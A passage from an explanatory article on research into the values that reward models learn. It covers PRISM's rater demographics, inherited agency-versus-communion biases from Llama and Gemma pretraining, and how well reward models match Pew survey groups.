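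Kirk and colleagues included samples from the United States and Britain matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, so that researchers could combine preferences more representatively. For other countries, they set quotas to keep the regions with the most Prolific workers from dominating. All participants had to speak English, and overall they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Even if researchers reweight the groups to correct their sizes, the data will still lack the opinions of people who never took part.

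The study's method removes some of the influences that affect voters elsewhere. Participants first rated answers from up to four models, using a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so people couldn't use their earlier scores as a reference. The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words, to stop length from deciding the ratings. They wrote no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

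Participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between groups may come from what they talked about. If one group mostly discussed religion and another mostly asked for recipes, a chatbot good at recipes would do better with the second group, even if both groups had the same taste in answers. Kirk and colleagues found that the type of conversation significantly affected the subjects people raised. Some subjects were also more common among particular groups, although every subject attracted people of varied backgrounds.

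Showing every group the same answers would solve this, but the researchers would then choose the questions and might leave out the ones that matter most to some participants. A fixed set of answers is better than PRISM for learning how the groups' tastes differ, but worse for learning what each group wants from a chatbot.

In their profiles, completed before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities out of 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Opinions were much more divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier ones.

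Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task may explain why people's choices differ from what they say matters to them. For example, someone who cares a lot about accuracy can't use it to choose between four accurate answers. Whatever the cause, a preference model could predict these people's choices very well and still misrepresent what they would say matters to them.

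### Same ratings, different starting model

Raters are not the only source of a preference model's tastes, because training on their ratings may leave some of the base model's leanings in place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings by asking preference models for one-word answers:

1. They took a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
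2. They had the preference model score many possible words as the answer, and ranked the words by score.
3. They used a dictionary made by psychologists to pick out words about *agency*, meaning individual goals and achievement, and *communion*, meaning relationships with others. "Success" and "freedom" belong to agency, and "love" and "family" to communion.
4. They found the median rank of each set of words, then repeated the test with other wordings and with questions about the worst thing ever.

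Scoring the words directly avoids waiting for a chatbot to write them. It also shows which words the preference model scores low, which would seldom appear in a chatbot's answers.

The method was applied to ten leading public preference models, six built from Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma. For questions about the best or greatest thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would favour it as an answer to both questions.

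The highest-scoring words for both the Gemma and Llama models included more communion words than agency words, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Among the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models, an average of five concerned communion and none concerned agency. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, and the agency words included "Freedom" and "Opportunity".

A second dictionary, covering moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse on the negative questions, so some of these rankings may reflect which words a model tends to score highly on any question rather than what it treats as good.

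The ten models also differed in size, training data and developer. In earlier work, Christian had compared two preference models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built from Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built from Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, so the starting model was the likely cause of the difference.

### Finding the difference in the language models

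If preference models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they come from. Christian and colleagues measured how likely the original Llama and Gemma models were to answer with each word. Llama leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion. The pattern appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text.

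To compare the two over their whole shared vocabulary, the researchers borrowed DPO's idea of treating the difference between two language models as a reward. Their score for each word is

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q is the probability that Llama does. If Gemma's probability is 0.01 and Llama's is 0.3, the score is 0.155 × 3.40, or about 0.53. The first part of the formula keeps rare words from dominating. A meaningless fragment with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger ratio, but its score is almost zero because neither model would ever say it.

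They checked the formula by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The score then placed all ten at the top of the list. When they compared the small versions of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 entries. "Love" came second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one. The gap generally grew with model size.

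Christian and colleagues did not trace the difference to particular texts, so its origin remains unknown. The people who wrote the text these companies used, and the engineers who selected it, may have influenced the preference models, but a description of the raters does not include either group.

### How much preference data closes the gap

In the controlled experiment, the researchers trained new preference models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, both already trained to follow instructions. They used the same preference data, training settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They saved copies during training and ranked the words again for each copy.

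Training on about 77,000 pairs brought the models' rankings closer together. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. Most of the change happened in the first third of training, after which the rankings settled with a gap still between them.

The team then trained on different amounts of data from another source. More pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and it took roughly 100,000 to close most of it. The source of the data made little difference. So raters can override a starting model's leaning with enough pairs, but some datasets may be too small. LitBench, for instance, has fewer than 44,000 training pairs.

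The figure of 100,000 comes from two small language models, one pair of values and, for these training runs, one question about the greatest thing ever, so it isn't a general threshold. The subject of the data probably matters too. A hundred thousand votes on cake recipes might leave a model's ranking of freedom and love unchanged, because the pairs would contain nothing relevant to that ranking.

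There were also two exceptions, both involving a third model that Christian and colleagues trained from Qwen, Alibaba's language model. This model leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. On the 77,000 pairs, its gap with the other two didn't narrow and may have widened. After training on more than 100,000 pairs from the other source, it still differed from both Llama and Gemma.

The other exception involves two preference models that another team had built from Llama and Gemma with more than 630,000 pairs. They still differed strikingly in their preference for agency and communion. That team had used regularisation, an extra term in the training that keeps a model from changing too much. It preserved the starting model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its leanings too. But the two teams' training differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect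 of regularisation. A proper test would train the same starting models on the same pairs with and without regularisation.

One-word answers are much shorter than the responses preference models usually score. Christian's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several words, which is encouraging, but a paragraph of advice has many more features that could raise or lower its score. The size of the difference in an ordinary conversation is still unclear.

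These results also don't settle whether raters or starting models matter more, because Christian and colleagues measured the ranks of words, while Ali and colleagues measured the toxicity and emotional awareness of chatbots' answers. The effects of the raters' sex, politics and ethnicity were consistent across seven starting models, so they don't seem to depend on one unusual model. To compare the two influences, a researcher could train Llama, Gemma and Qwen on several groups' ratings of the same answers, then have members of every group judge all the results.

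### Matching a model to a demographic group

Measuring whose opinions a finished preference model resembles takes far fewer resources than changing the raters or the starting model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public preference models with human opinions from two sources, PRISM and a set of 493 Pew survey questions answered by 60 groups of Americans.

For each question, the preference model scores every possible answer. Elle turned the scores into shares that add up to one:

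share of answer c = e^(r_c) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

where r_c is the score of answer c and the sum covers all the answers. She then compared these shares with the proportions of people in a group who chose each answer. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the measure of distance was how much of the total would have to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a question has three ordered answers. The model's shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the group's are 40%, 30% and 30%. To match the group, 30% has to move from the first answer to the second, and 20% from the second to the third. That makes a distance of 0.5 out of a possible 2, so the match is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. The model's overall match with the group is the average over all the questions.

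The choice of model affected this number more than the choice of group. On PRISM, with all participants combined, the best model scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. Part of that range may come from how widely a model spaces its scores. A model that scores two answers 1 and 0 produces shares of 73% and 27%, while one that scores them 5 and 0 produces 99% and 1%. Both models rank the same answer first, but the second would look like a poor match for any group whose members disagree.

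The order of the groups was more consistent across models. Elle ranked the groups by how well each model matched them on the Pew questions, and the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical order. Agreement was strongest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and weakest for ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so newer preference models may differ.

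The models' match with Southerners who had little formal education doesn't show that such people rated the training data or that the models share their outlook, because a model with no opinion can match some groups better than others. If a model splits evenly between two answers, its match with a group divided 55 to 45 is 0.95, but its match with a group divided 90 to 10 is only 0.60, because the first group is more evenly divided. This could help explain why the models matched people at the political extremes worse than those who belonged to neither main party.

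To rule this out, one could add an artificial model that gives every answer the same share. If it ranked the groups in much the same order as the real models did, the ranking would reveal little about the real models' opinions. One could also score the answers without the questions to check whether a model prefers certain phrases, such as the moderate "somewhat agree".

Elle also tried telling the models whose opinions to adopt. Some prompts described a person from the group, some told the model to answer as a member of it, and some gave the person's answer to a question about their background. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without these prompts. Kumar and colleagues had more success with subreddit names, but they included the names in training, so their models could learn what each one implied. A preference model trained on votes without such descriptions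 has not been trained to adjust its scores to them.

Tests of stereotypes gave no common pattern either. One included some questions without the information needed to answer them, such as which of two men had planted a bomb. Some models tended to choose the stereotyped answer, and others tended to answer that it was impossible to know. The models differed in starting point, training data and size, and Elle didn't vary any of these separately.

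The same problem limits any conclusion about where the opinions came from. A preference model could resemble a group because its raters belonged to that group, because other raters happened to share its opinions, or because the starting model already leaned toward those opinions. Raters might also have rewarded confident or cautious wording that happened to accompany them.

A useful first check would be to score the starting model on the same questions. If it already matched Southerners best, and training on ratings left the match unchanged, the raters could not have introduced the resemblance. If the match appeared only after training, the next step would be to train the same starting model on another group's ratings of the same answers and see whether the match reappeared.
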